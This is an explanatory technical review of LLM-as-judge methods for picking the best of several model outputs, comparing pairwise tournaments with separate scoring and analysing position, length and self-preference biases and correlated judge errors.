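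As evidence accumulates, the two draws more often produce the same candidate, and the program compares it with itself. Wu and Liu allow this because it minimizes regret. A program for selecting an output should draw again until it has two different candidates.

Keeping a separate record for each pair is also inefficient when comparisons are scarce. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, so 40 to 80 comparisons leave most pairs untested. Bhandari (2026) simulated this situation in *PARWiS*, using ratings of 20 jokes. Double Thompson sampling found the best joke in 17% of 30 runs with 40 comparisons and 47% with 80. PARWiS, which estimates one score per item and picks the pairs that could change the ranking most, found it in 47% of runs regardless of the number of comparisons. These results are weak evidence, because PARWiS did not improve with more comparisons and random pairing did no better than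 guessing even with 80.

### Using comparisons to build new candidates

Comparisons can also guide the writing of new candidates. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, start with a pool of answers from one model and repeat three steps:

1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the results so far, with an estimate of how uncertain each score is.
2. Draw a plausible score for each candidate, pair those with the highest draws, and have the same model judge them.
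3. Choose a few "parent" answers, mostly by another random draw, and show them to the model with their estimated scores so that it can write improved answers, which join the pool.

The program stops using a candidate once the top of its plausible score range falls below the bottom of another candidate's range. It includes some recent answers with uncertain scores among the parents so that new ones aren't overlooked. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the program discards the result if the verdicts differ. The final output is the candidate with the highest estimated score.

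The researchers tested the method on 150 multiple-choice questions from MathBench, using a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. Each cycle produced 12 new answers from six parents. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten cycles and reached 94% by the 64th. The strongest alternative was 22 points lower. On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached 37.4% after 200 cycles, beating the two other iterative methods by over 12 points.

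Ordinary best-of-N, with the same judge and score-fitting method, did much worse than the evolutionary loop on MathBench but was competitive with it on LiveCodeBench. This comparison measures the effect of the whole loop, so it does not show how much Thompson sampling adds over random pairs. The loop also uses far more computation, since 150 cycles of 12 answers make 1,800 candidates per question, before counting the comparisons. On LiveCodeBench, the model was also given each program's results on a few public tests, so comparisons were not the only feedback. A biased judge is a greater risk in this loop than in a single round of selection, because answers that exploit the bias become parents of the next ones.

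Singh and colleagues combined V1 with a method that repeatedly merges groups of answers into new ones. After every two rounds of merging, V1 kept the best eight of 16 answers for the next round. The combination reached 93.3% accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, in less time than merging alone took to reach similar accuracy.

### When are the extra rounds worth the wait?

An adaptive schedule has to wait for one round of results before it can choose the next pairs. Suppose a verdict takes 20 seconds and any number of calls can run at once. With 16 candidates and three comparisons per candidate, V1 makes 48 comparisons in about six rounds, which takes about two minutes. A round-robin of all 120 pairs takes 20 seconds, and so do 48 random pairs. In the LiveCodeBench ablation, V1 solved five more of the 131 problems than random pairs did, but with these timings its judging would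 take about six times as long.

Choosing pairs based on earlier results saves few comparisons when there are few candidates. At three comparisons per candidate, V1 makes 24 comparisons among eight candidates, while a round-robin makes 28. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a Swiss schedule to rank a coding agent's attempts during training. The schedule needed 20 comparisons for eight attempts, but for six attempts it made all 15 possible comparisons. For groups of up to four, the researchers compared every pair. Even so, judging added about 20% to the training time of their smaller model.

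With 64 candidates, by contrast, a Swiss schedule needs less than a tenth of the comparisons in a round-robin. Adaptive scheduling therefore makes most sense for large pools, or for candidates that take a lot of work to judge, such as long coding sessions. It is harder to run with human judges. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos point out that random pairs can be ready before the annotators start, whereas the organizers of a Swiss tournament have to collect and analyze each round of verdicts before they can assign the next pairs.

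## Does comparing outputs in pairs pick better ones than scoring each alone?

Comparing outputs in pairs often picks better ones than scoring each alone, but not always. It helps most when a judge would otherwise give several candidates the same score. It also makes the judge read more text. In a small test, scoring each candidate alone did better and used less than half as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

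### The case for each side

Reading two answers together shows where they differ. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* gives an example from a mathematics competition, which asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be arranged around a circle so that no two neighbors multiply to more than 20, with rotations counted as different. Two solutions use almost the same steps, but one fixes the 7 in place and gets 8, while the other allows for its seven possible positions and gets 56. Either solution might look fine alone, but a judge that reads both can go straight to the step where they differ.

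Comparing answers in pairs also avoids tied scores. If a judge gives two answers 85 out of 100, the program has to pick one at random, even if the judge would have preferred one when asked to compare them. A judge that compares answers also doesn't need to score them on a consistent scale. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, identifies calibration, or keeping scores consistent with quality, as the main weakness of pointwise reward models.

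The case for scoring is mostly about cost:

| Method | Calls for N candidates | Answers the judge reads | Calls and answers read for N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | N | N | 16 and 16 |
| Knockout | N−1 | 2(N−1) | 15 and 30 |
| Round-robin | N(N−1)/2 | N(N−1) | 120 and 240 |

Presenting each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls for the knockout and the round-robin. Scoring calls can also all run at once, and a late candidate needs only one more call. Comparison can also amplify some of a judge's biases. According to the survey, position bias is especially troublesome when two answers are close in quality, which is where comparing them side by side should be most useful.

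### How agreement across prompts hides failure within them

Landesberg's best-of-4 study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated three candidates, one of them under different instructions, and a larger Llama model generated the fourth. GPT-5 scored each candidate from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. The dataset also had a reference score for each candidate, which Landesberg treated as the candidate's true quality.

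Landesberg calls the share of the possible gain that a judge captures its recovery:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{E[Q_{\text{judge}}]-E[Q_{\text{random}}]}{E[Q_{\text{best}}]-E[Q_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the chosen candidate, averaged over prompts. In the sky example, picking D gains two of the three possible points, a recovery of 67%. A judge that does worse than random has a negative recovery.

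GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0% despite its overall correlation of 0.47, and it picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, against about 25% for guessing. A small invented example shows how a high correlation can go with poor choices:

| Question | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy | B | 8 | 9 |
| Hard | C | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | D | 2 | 3 |

The judge's scores correlate at 0.95 with the true qualities, because both are high for the easy question and low for the hard one. But the judge picks the worse answer for both questions, so its recovery is −100%.

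In the real data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores. Landesberg removed these differences by subtracting each prompt's average from its candidates' scores, which left the within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

In an idealized case, recovery equals this within-prompt correlation. Suppose the qualities of a prompt's candidates and the judge's scores follow the same bell curve with an average of zero, and their correlation is $\rho$. A candidate with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The judge picks the candidate with the highest score, so its pick has an expected quality of $\rho$ times the expected highest score. Scores and qualities have the same distribution, so the expected highest score equals the expected highest quality. A random pick has an expected quality of zero, so recovery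 is $\rho$.

Real judges come close to this. Landesberg had five other models score the candidates for 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

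The formula predicts 27% for GPT-5, six points more than it achieved. Ties are a likely reason, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both candidates the same score in 67% of pairs. Ties probably lowered GPT-5's result by more than those six points, since they also lower the correlation.

### Landesberg's pairwise tests

If GPT-5 can tell which of two answers is better even when it gives them the same score, asking it to choose between them should show this. Landesberg tested this by having GPT-5 both score and compare the answers in 7,000 pairs. The share of ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparisons, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which raised both recovery figures.

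This is best-of-2, though, and larger sets are harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents and found that accuracy dropped when the judge had to pick the one sound candidate from among four to seven flawed ones instead of from a pair.

In Landesberg's first test with four candidates, choosing by win rate still did better than scoring each candidate alone, with a recovery of 51.3% against 20.7% on 3,741 prompts. But only 0.02% of prompts had all six comparisons, so the winner could depend on which pairs were compared.

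The strict version of the test ran the full round-robin and counted tokens, and here comparison lost:

| Judge | Method | Calls per prompt | Total tokens | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Scoring | 4 | 199,087 | 26.2% |
| | Full round-robin | 6 | 478,549 | 12.3% |
| | Partial round-robin | 4 | see below | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Scoring | 4 | 180,389 | 79.8% |
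| | Full round-robin | 6 | 370,950 | 68.6% |
| | Partial round-robin | 4 | see below | 73.2% |

The round-robin needs only two more calls than scoring, but it used more than twice as many tokens because the judge reads 12 answers instead of four. Per token, scoring gained about five times as much as the round-robin with GPT-4.1-mini and more than twice as much with GPT-5.

The partial round-robin is a simulation that keeps four of the six comparisons. Landesberg describes it as using the same number of tokens as scoring, but it actually matches scoring in the number of calls. Two-thirds of GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons would take about 319,000 tokens, well above the 199,087 for scoring, so comparison lost even with a larger token budget.

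These samples are very small. In the main test, the 95% confidence interval for recovery was about ±2 points with 5,000 prompts. If prompts vary as much here, it would be about ±16 points with 100 prompts and ±25 with 40, so the deficits of 14 and 11 points could be due to chance. With both judges, four comparisons also did better than six, which looks like noise.

GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main test. Noise is unlikely to account for the gap, and Landesberg doesn't explain it. The candidates here may have been easier to tell apart. In the main data, adding just one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The strict test is good evidence that comparison can fail to help, but weak evidence that scoring is better.

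### The same judge used both ways

The cleanest tests elsewhere also keep the judge fixed and change only its task. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two general-purpose models choose among eight solutions to each problem. For pointwise selection, the judge marked every step of a solution right or wrong, and the solution with the highest share of correct steps won. For pairwise selection, they ran a knockout tournament. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on seven tests, mostly in mathematics.

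| Model that wrote the solutions | Judge | Pointwise | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | QwQ-32B | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 65.5% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | QwQ-32B | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 69.0% | 67.7% |

Scoring took eight judge calls and the knockout took seven, though the knockout judge read two solutions per call, or 14 in total, instead of eight. Comparison did better by one to two points in three cases and worse by about one point in the fourth. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, since every solution in which the judge finds no error scores 100%.

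Zhang and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores the steps of one solution at a time. It reached 69.3% and 70.7% on the two sets of solutions, higher than any of the knockouts. Someone who can train a specialist judge may gain more from doing so than from switching to comparison.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* compares its knockout with separate approval, using the same five judges, each of which assesses a single aspect. In the knockout, the judges vote on each match between two candidates. In separate approval, they accept or reject every candidate, and the one with the most approvals wins. With eight candidates, the knockout did better in all 15 combinations of generator and task. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition was 82.7% with the knockout and 78.0% with approval. The researchers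 tested ten of the combinations for statistical significance, and the advantage was significant in seven.

The knockout took 70 calls and approval took 40. Each knockout call also contained two solutions, so the total input could be up to about four times as long. Approval is also a very coarse scale, because five judges can give a candidate only six different totals. With eight candidates, at least two must tie.

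With the paper's general-purpose judge and five votes per match, however, the knockout did worse than separate approval in nine of ten combinations. It scored 69.3% on AIME for GPT-5.2. The judge's criteria can therefore matter more than whether it evaluates answers one at a time or in pairs.

Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Knockout LLM Assessment*. Their judge reads two answers and scores each, the higher-scoring answer advances, and an answer's final score is its average across its matches. They tested three Llama judges on university exam answers and machine translations. The average correlation with expert scores rose from 0.405 for separate scoring to 0.441 for the knockout, and to 0.475 when the judge saw each pair in both orders, which doubled the computation again.

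But the largest judge, with 70 billion parameters, did worse on translations, where its correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268. Sandan and colleagues suggest that this judge could already assess a translation well alone, and that seeing a second one only added noise. Their test is also weak evidence about best-of-N, because a correlation across many questions can rise without the judge choosing any better within each one. Some of the gain may come simply from averaging several scores.

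### Tests in which the judges differ too

Studies that compare a purpose-built pairwise judge with older reward models report much larger gains. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 432,000 judgments written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Given two solutions to a mathematics problem, the model writes out its reasoning about both and marks each as correct or incorrect. The knockout pairs only solutions with different final answers, and it eliminates both if the judge marks both as incorrect. The table gives the average accuracy over three generators and pools of 16, 32 and 64 candidates.

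| Method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| PairJudge knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |
| Majority voting | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| Best pointwise reward model | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Pairwise model without written reasoning | 62.4% | 27.8% |

The model in the last row also reads two solutions at once, but it did worse than the best pointwise model on both tests. Seeing solutions in pairs was clearly not enough to beat pointwise scoring, and the written reasoning probably accounts for much of PairJudge's lead. That reasoning also makes the computing budgets very unequal, because a knockout of 64 solutions takes up to 63 written analyses, while a pointwise reward model needs 64 quick passes that each produce one or a few numbers. However, Liu and colleagues report that PairJudge also beat a critic model, which writes a critique before its verdict, when both had the same computing budget.

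The same problem affects *Reward Reasoning Model*, where a 32-billion-parameter judge reasons at length before each verdict. Choosing among 32 candidates by knockout, it averaged 77.4% on three tests of knowledge and mathematics, against 55.8% for a 27-billion-parameter pointwise reward model. The researchers also trained a pairwise judge of the same size on the same data but without the reasoning. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the judge that reasoned picked the better answer 98.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the one that didn't. Reasoning makes a large difference even when both judges compare pairs.

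Pairwise comparison has a smaller lead over stronger pointwise models. With eight solutions per problem from the MATH test, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 88.7%. The process reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 87.8% with 7 billion parameters and 88.5% with 72 billion. But the judge's 88.7% matches the result for eight votes per comparison, which takes 56 long calls per problem, while a pointwise model needs eight short ones. With one vote per comparison, the judge reached 88.2%, 0.4 points above the pointwise model of its own size. A full round-robin with one vote per comparison added only another 0.3 points and needed four times as many comparisons.

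### Which conditions favor comparison?

Pairwise comparison has an advantage when differences in quality are small, provided that the judge can detect them. In 3,662 of Landesberg's pairs, GPT-5 gave both outputs the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared these outputs directly, it gave a verdict 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time, whereas breaking the ties at random would have been right half the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest gaps in quality to 94.1% for the largest.

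A coarse scale also favors comparison, but a finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra levels. Landesberg simulated judges that were equally noisy but had different numbers of possible scores. Recovery was 57.6% with a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Twenty levels would therefore have worked nearly as well as a continuous scale if GPT-5 had not given so many of a prompt's candidates the same score.

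Scoring each candidate several times and averaging the scores can also break ties. On 500 prompts, five scores per candidate cut first-place ties from 99% to 29% of prompts, but raised accuracy by only three percentage points. Rescoring just the top two candidates when they were close gave most of that gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Comparison should suit tasks with many acceptable answers, because approving an answer doesn't show how good it is. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, models suggested White's 14th move in a chess game, and a chess engine valued the chosen move in pawns. When the small Qwen3-8B suggested the moves, the chosen move was worth an average of 1.22 pawns with the knockout and 0.68 with separate approval. With GPT-5.2, the difference was only 0.13 pawns. The researchers did not test essays or summaries, so the evidence for open-ended writing comes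 mainly from Landesberg's chat prompts, where the results conflict. V1 beat separate ratings on programming problems, so comparison can also help when an answer is simply right or wrong.

Finally, pairwise comparison needs a sufficiently accurate judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on difficult pairs of chat answers from RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 60.1% of the time without written reasoning and 78.8% with it, for less than twice the computation. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was right 44.5% of the time without reasoning and only 46.6% with it. If a judge is wrong more often than right, a knockout tournament does worse than picking at random, and every extra round lowers the chance that a good answer survives.

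## What if the judge makes the same mistake every time?

Voting cancels out a judge's random mistakes but not an error the judge repeats every time it sees the same pair. Comparing each candidate with more opponents or asking different judges can still help, but only if the mistakes differ from one pair or judge to the next.

### Why five votes can be worth little more than one

Suppose a judge is right in 70% of comparisons. If the errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time. Now suppose the judge is always right on 55% of pairs, always wrong on 20%, and right 60% of the time on the remaining 25%. A single vote is still right 70% of the time, but voting helps only with the last group, where a majority of five is right 68% of the time:

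$$0.55 + 0.25 \times 0.68 = 0.72.$$

Even a thousand votes could not raise the accuracy above 80%. With five votes like these per match, the earlier knockout of eight candidates, 30% of them correct, would pick a correct output about 61% of the time instead of 77%.

A judge that repeats its verdicts can look more reliable than it is. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of edited images, qwen3.5 reversed only 10.5% of its verdicts when asked the same question again, but 60.9% when the two images swapped places.

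Different models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to about 2.0, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

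On 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, the nine judges again counted for only about two independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. However, identifying the best judge requires pairs for which the correct choice is already known, and the panel included older models such as GPT-4o. Choosing judges from different developers helped little, since the three most correlated pairs of judges each came from two different developers.

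Different judges seem especially likely to share a mistake when one of them makes it with high confidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that one specialized judge had made with high confidence and put the same questions to three language models. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

### What more opponents can recover

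*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) analyzes a judge that always gives the same answer for the same pair. Each answer is right with probability at least $0.5+\gamma$, and errors on different pairs are independent. No method can reliably recover the exact order, because the only direct evidence about two candidates next to each other in the true order is a single answer that may be wrong. But with high probability, the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers puts each of the $N$ candidates within $O(\log N)$ places of its true position.

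The proof starts from a simple observation. A ranking that differs from the true one on $d$ pairs can fit the verdicts equally well only if at least half of those $d$ verdicts are wrong. The probability of that is at most

$$e^{-2d\gamma^2}.$$

If the judge is right 70% of the time, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the bound is 45% for a ranking that differs on 10 pairs and 0.03% for one that differs on 100. Small mistakes can therefore remain in the ranking, but large ones are unlikely because they conflict with too much evidence.

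*Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) notes that no algorithm can reliably beat this log N limit. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Penna, 2025) gives an algorithm that reaches the limit in O(N log N) steps, as fast as sorting with a perfect judge, when each verdict has less than a 25% chance of being wrong.

With 64 best-of-N candidates and a judge that is right on 70% of pairs, the best candidate wins all six of its matches in a knockout with probability $0.7^6$, or 12%. Repeating each match doesn't change that, because the judge makes the same mistakes again. In a round-robin, the best candidate wins 44.1 matches on average and the second-best 43.7, and the average drops by another 0.4 with each further place. Luck typically moves a candidate's total by three or four wins, so the round-robin often misses the best candidate but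 almost never picks one from the bottom half.

These results depend on the judge's errors being independent from pair to pair. Suppose the judge is biased toward long answers and picks one padded, mediocre candidate over each of the others 80% of the time. That candidate will win about 50 comparisons on average and finish first. Adding opponents helps average out errors specific to particular pairs, but not a consistent bias toward a feature such as length.

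### How strong is position bias today?

The usual test for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often the preferred answer changes. Random noise also causes some of these flips. At a Bradley-Terry margin of 1, an unbiased judge prefers the better candidate 73% of the time, so two independent verdicts disagree 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%, of the time. A flip pattern suggests position bias when the judge picks the first slot in both orders much more often than the second slot in both orders, or the reverse.

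Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed their pick for 24% to 53% of pairs. Whether they favored the first or second position depended mainly on where the article appeared in the prompt. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article.

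Newer judges vary widely:

- In *CodeHOI* (2026), a test of computer-generated hand movements, four judges including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 changed their preference in 11.7% to 20.0% of pairs.
- *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, found an average swap error of 31.4% across eight judges. This includes changes to and from a tie.
- *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias on the same summaries.
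- *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concludes that position bias has "almost disappeared" from the 2026 language models it tested.

Part of the spread probably comes from how similar the two texts in each pair are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models judge which of two texts was easier to read, and found position bias mostly on pairs of similar difficulty. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were nearly paraphrases of each other, which would make high flip rates likely. Consistency also improved when Jayarao and colleagues let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge reason before answering. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%.

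### Asking in both orders

Suppose that being shown first adds a bonus $b$ to a candidate's score, and that the better candidate has a true margin of $d$. The better candidate then wins with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it comes second. If the two verdicts are otherwise independent, the odds that both are right rather than both wrong are

$$e^{d+b}\times e^{d-b} = e^{2d}.$$

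The bonus cancels. When the two orders agree, their shared verdict is equally trustworthy however biased the judge is. A biased judge simply agrees with itself less often, as this example with a true margin of 1 shows:

| | No position bias | Bonus of 3 for the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 53% | 12% |
| Both verdicts wrong | 7% | 2% |
| Verdicts contradict each other | 39% | 87% |
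| Estimated margin, counting contradictions as ties | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Estimated margin, discarding contradictions | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Counting a contradiction as a tie, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) does, keeps every pair but makes margins look too small when the bias is strong. Discarding contradictions makes margins look too large and removes mostly close pairs, which may include the one between the two leaders. Picking a winner at random gives the same result as a tie on average but adds noise. A knockout tournament has few other options, because one output must advance. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) instead averages graded verdicts over the two orders, so a strong preference in one order can outweigh a slight one in the other.

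When a judge contradicts itself after the two answers swap positions, counting the pair as a tie is usually safest for choosing a winner from many comparisons. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that exactly one of the two contradictory verdicts names the better answer, so picking one at random is right half the time. Scoring contradictions as failures would give no credit for those correct picks. This may be why *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping positions lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately misleading pairs.

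In a round-robin, showing each pair once, with every candidate first in half of its comparisons, takes half as many comparisons as showing each pair in both orders. No candidate then gains a consistent advantage from its position, although position bias still adds noise.

Letting the judge declare a tie is of limited help. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their simple prompt, verdicts from the two orders differed more often in six of eight settings, partly because judges switched between a winner and a tie. When judges assessed each criterion separately, having them write an analysis first and allowing "Equal" together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But the same summary then won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases, compared with 37% to 73% when judges wrote the analysis but had no "Equal" option. Without human labels, we can't tell from the study how many of the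 lost winners were actually better.

### Length and a judge's own writing

When Zarei and colleagues compared summaries from the models' first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. On average, the winning summary was 13 or 14 words longer than the losing one. The researchers then had the models rewrite every summary to about 10% of the article's length, and the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can contain more of the article.

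*Judging the Judges* distinguishes a preference for length from a preference for completeness. When one answer was padded with extra text, a Gemini Pro model, a Gemini Flash model and Llama preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When the shorter answer was missing real content, all five usually preferred the complete one.

Recent studies disagree about how much length bias remains. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost none in 21 judges, while *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of the 2026 language models it tested. The two used different tests, so it is worth checking a particular judge on pairs that differ only in padding.

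Self-preference is harder to measure. A model may favor its own answer because the answer is better, or because it misses a mistake it also made when writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only how much more often a judge favors its own poor answer than an equally poor answer from a similar model.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, even without names attached. Showing the names slightly reduced the effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no generated text, so writing style could not affect the scores. Self-preference disappeared in blind tests, but judges gave higher scores to anything labeled as their own. Hiding names removes this labeling bias but not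 any preference for a familiar style.

If one model writes all the candidates, self-preference gives none of them a general advantage, but the judge may still be wrong about the same things as the writer. If several models write them, the simplest protection against self-preference is to keep each model from judging its own work. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) did this in a Swiss tournament of research ideas.

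### Can comparing side by side make a bias worse?

A judge can make the same mistake every time when one answer is attractive but wrong. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 319 pairs in which the worse answer looked polished but did not follow the instruction, and on 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

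| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparison did worse than separate scoring on every misleading set and better on every ordinary one. The harm was much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may be smaller still for current models. The benefit on ordinary pairs is less certain, because the separate scores there were the judge's plain ratings, which produce more ties. For the misleading pairs, the researchers calculated finer-grained scores from the judge's probabilities.

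Jeong and colleagues also read 100 of the judges' wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the worse answer but chose that answer anyway. In one case, the instruction was to write a witty headline that summarized an article about spinach and intelligence. The judge noted that "Spinach It To Win" might be exaggerated and too informal, but preferred it for being engaging.

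One proposed remedy is to have the judge analyze each answer alone, then compare the two using both analyses. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, matching separate scoring, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. When the worse answer was given superficial features that a judge favored, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of separate scores. Part of this gap comes from the methods themselves, because a small shift in the judge's assessment can reverse a close comparison without changing a coarse score.

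### Five different questions or the same question five times?

If repeated votes share their errors, basing each vote on a different criterion may work better. Guan and Du tested this in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. Eight candidates entered a knockout, and five votes decided each match. In one version, five judges each had their own criterion, which for mathematics were units, overall quality, mistakes, domain knowledge and unusual cases. In the other, one general judge answered "which solution is better?" five times. Both versions used the same underlying model and number of calls, and showed each pair in both orders.

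The table gives results for candidates written by GPT-5.2 and judged by GPT-5-mini. The last column shows how often the five specific judges chose the right answer when comparing it with a wrong one.

| Test | One general vote | Five general votes | Five specific judges | Accuracy per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (150 competition problems) | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| HMMT (93 competition problems) | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% | 82.9% |
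| Humanity's Last Exam (300 expert questions) | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 78.4% |
| Legal chess moves (300 positions) | 59.3% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 87.9% |
| Best chess move (300 positions, in pawns) | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.98 | n/a |

On AIME, adding four general votes per match led to four more solved problems, and replacing the general votes with specific ones led to another 20. The general judge sometimes barely helped. With one general vote per match, the selected chess move was legal 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a single answer with no selection. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the specific judges also beat five general votes on every test, by 2.0 to 6.3 percentage points on the four tests that have right answers.

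The bracket draw affected accuracy less than the judges did. Across five random brackets, accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% on AIME and from 36.6% to 40.9% on HMMT. The worst HMMT bracket only matched the accuracy of having the same judges approve answers separately. Depending on the judge, 89% to 98% of triples were free of preference cycles, compared with 75% expected from random verdicts.

Comparing each candidate with more opponents improved accuracy, although adding more identical votes had not. On the legal-move test, the researchers also compared all 28 pairs and chose the candidate that won the most matches. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 75.7%, more than half of the way to the 80% that a perfect choice among the eight would have reached. This took four times as many comparisons as the knockout, whose judges already read 140 solutions per problem, compared with 40 for separate approval.

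Guan and Du did not measure how the judges' errors correlate, so it isn't clear that different criteria work by making errors more independent. Their specific prompts also tell the judge what to check, so better instructions may account for much of the gain. The study did not test five votes from the single best specific judge, which would have helped separate the two explanations. The writers and judges mostly came from the same model family, and the tests included no summaries, long-form writing or code.

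### How often do people disagree?

Human judges disagree in about a quarter to a third of comparisons. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a second group that supplied no training data agreed about 77% of the time. In the study of research reports, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time.

People sometimes disagree about which answer is better because one of them is mistaken. A survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback by Liu and colleagues gives the example of someone who asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, so anyone who finds the first more accurate is mistaken. But if one person wants blunt criticism of a poem and another wants encouragement, neither is wrong.

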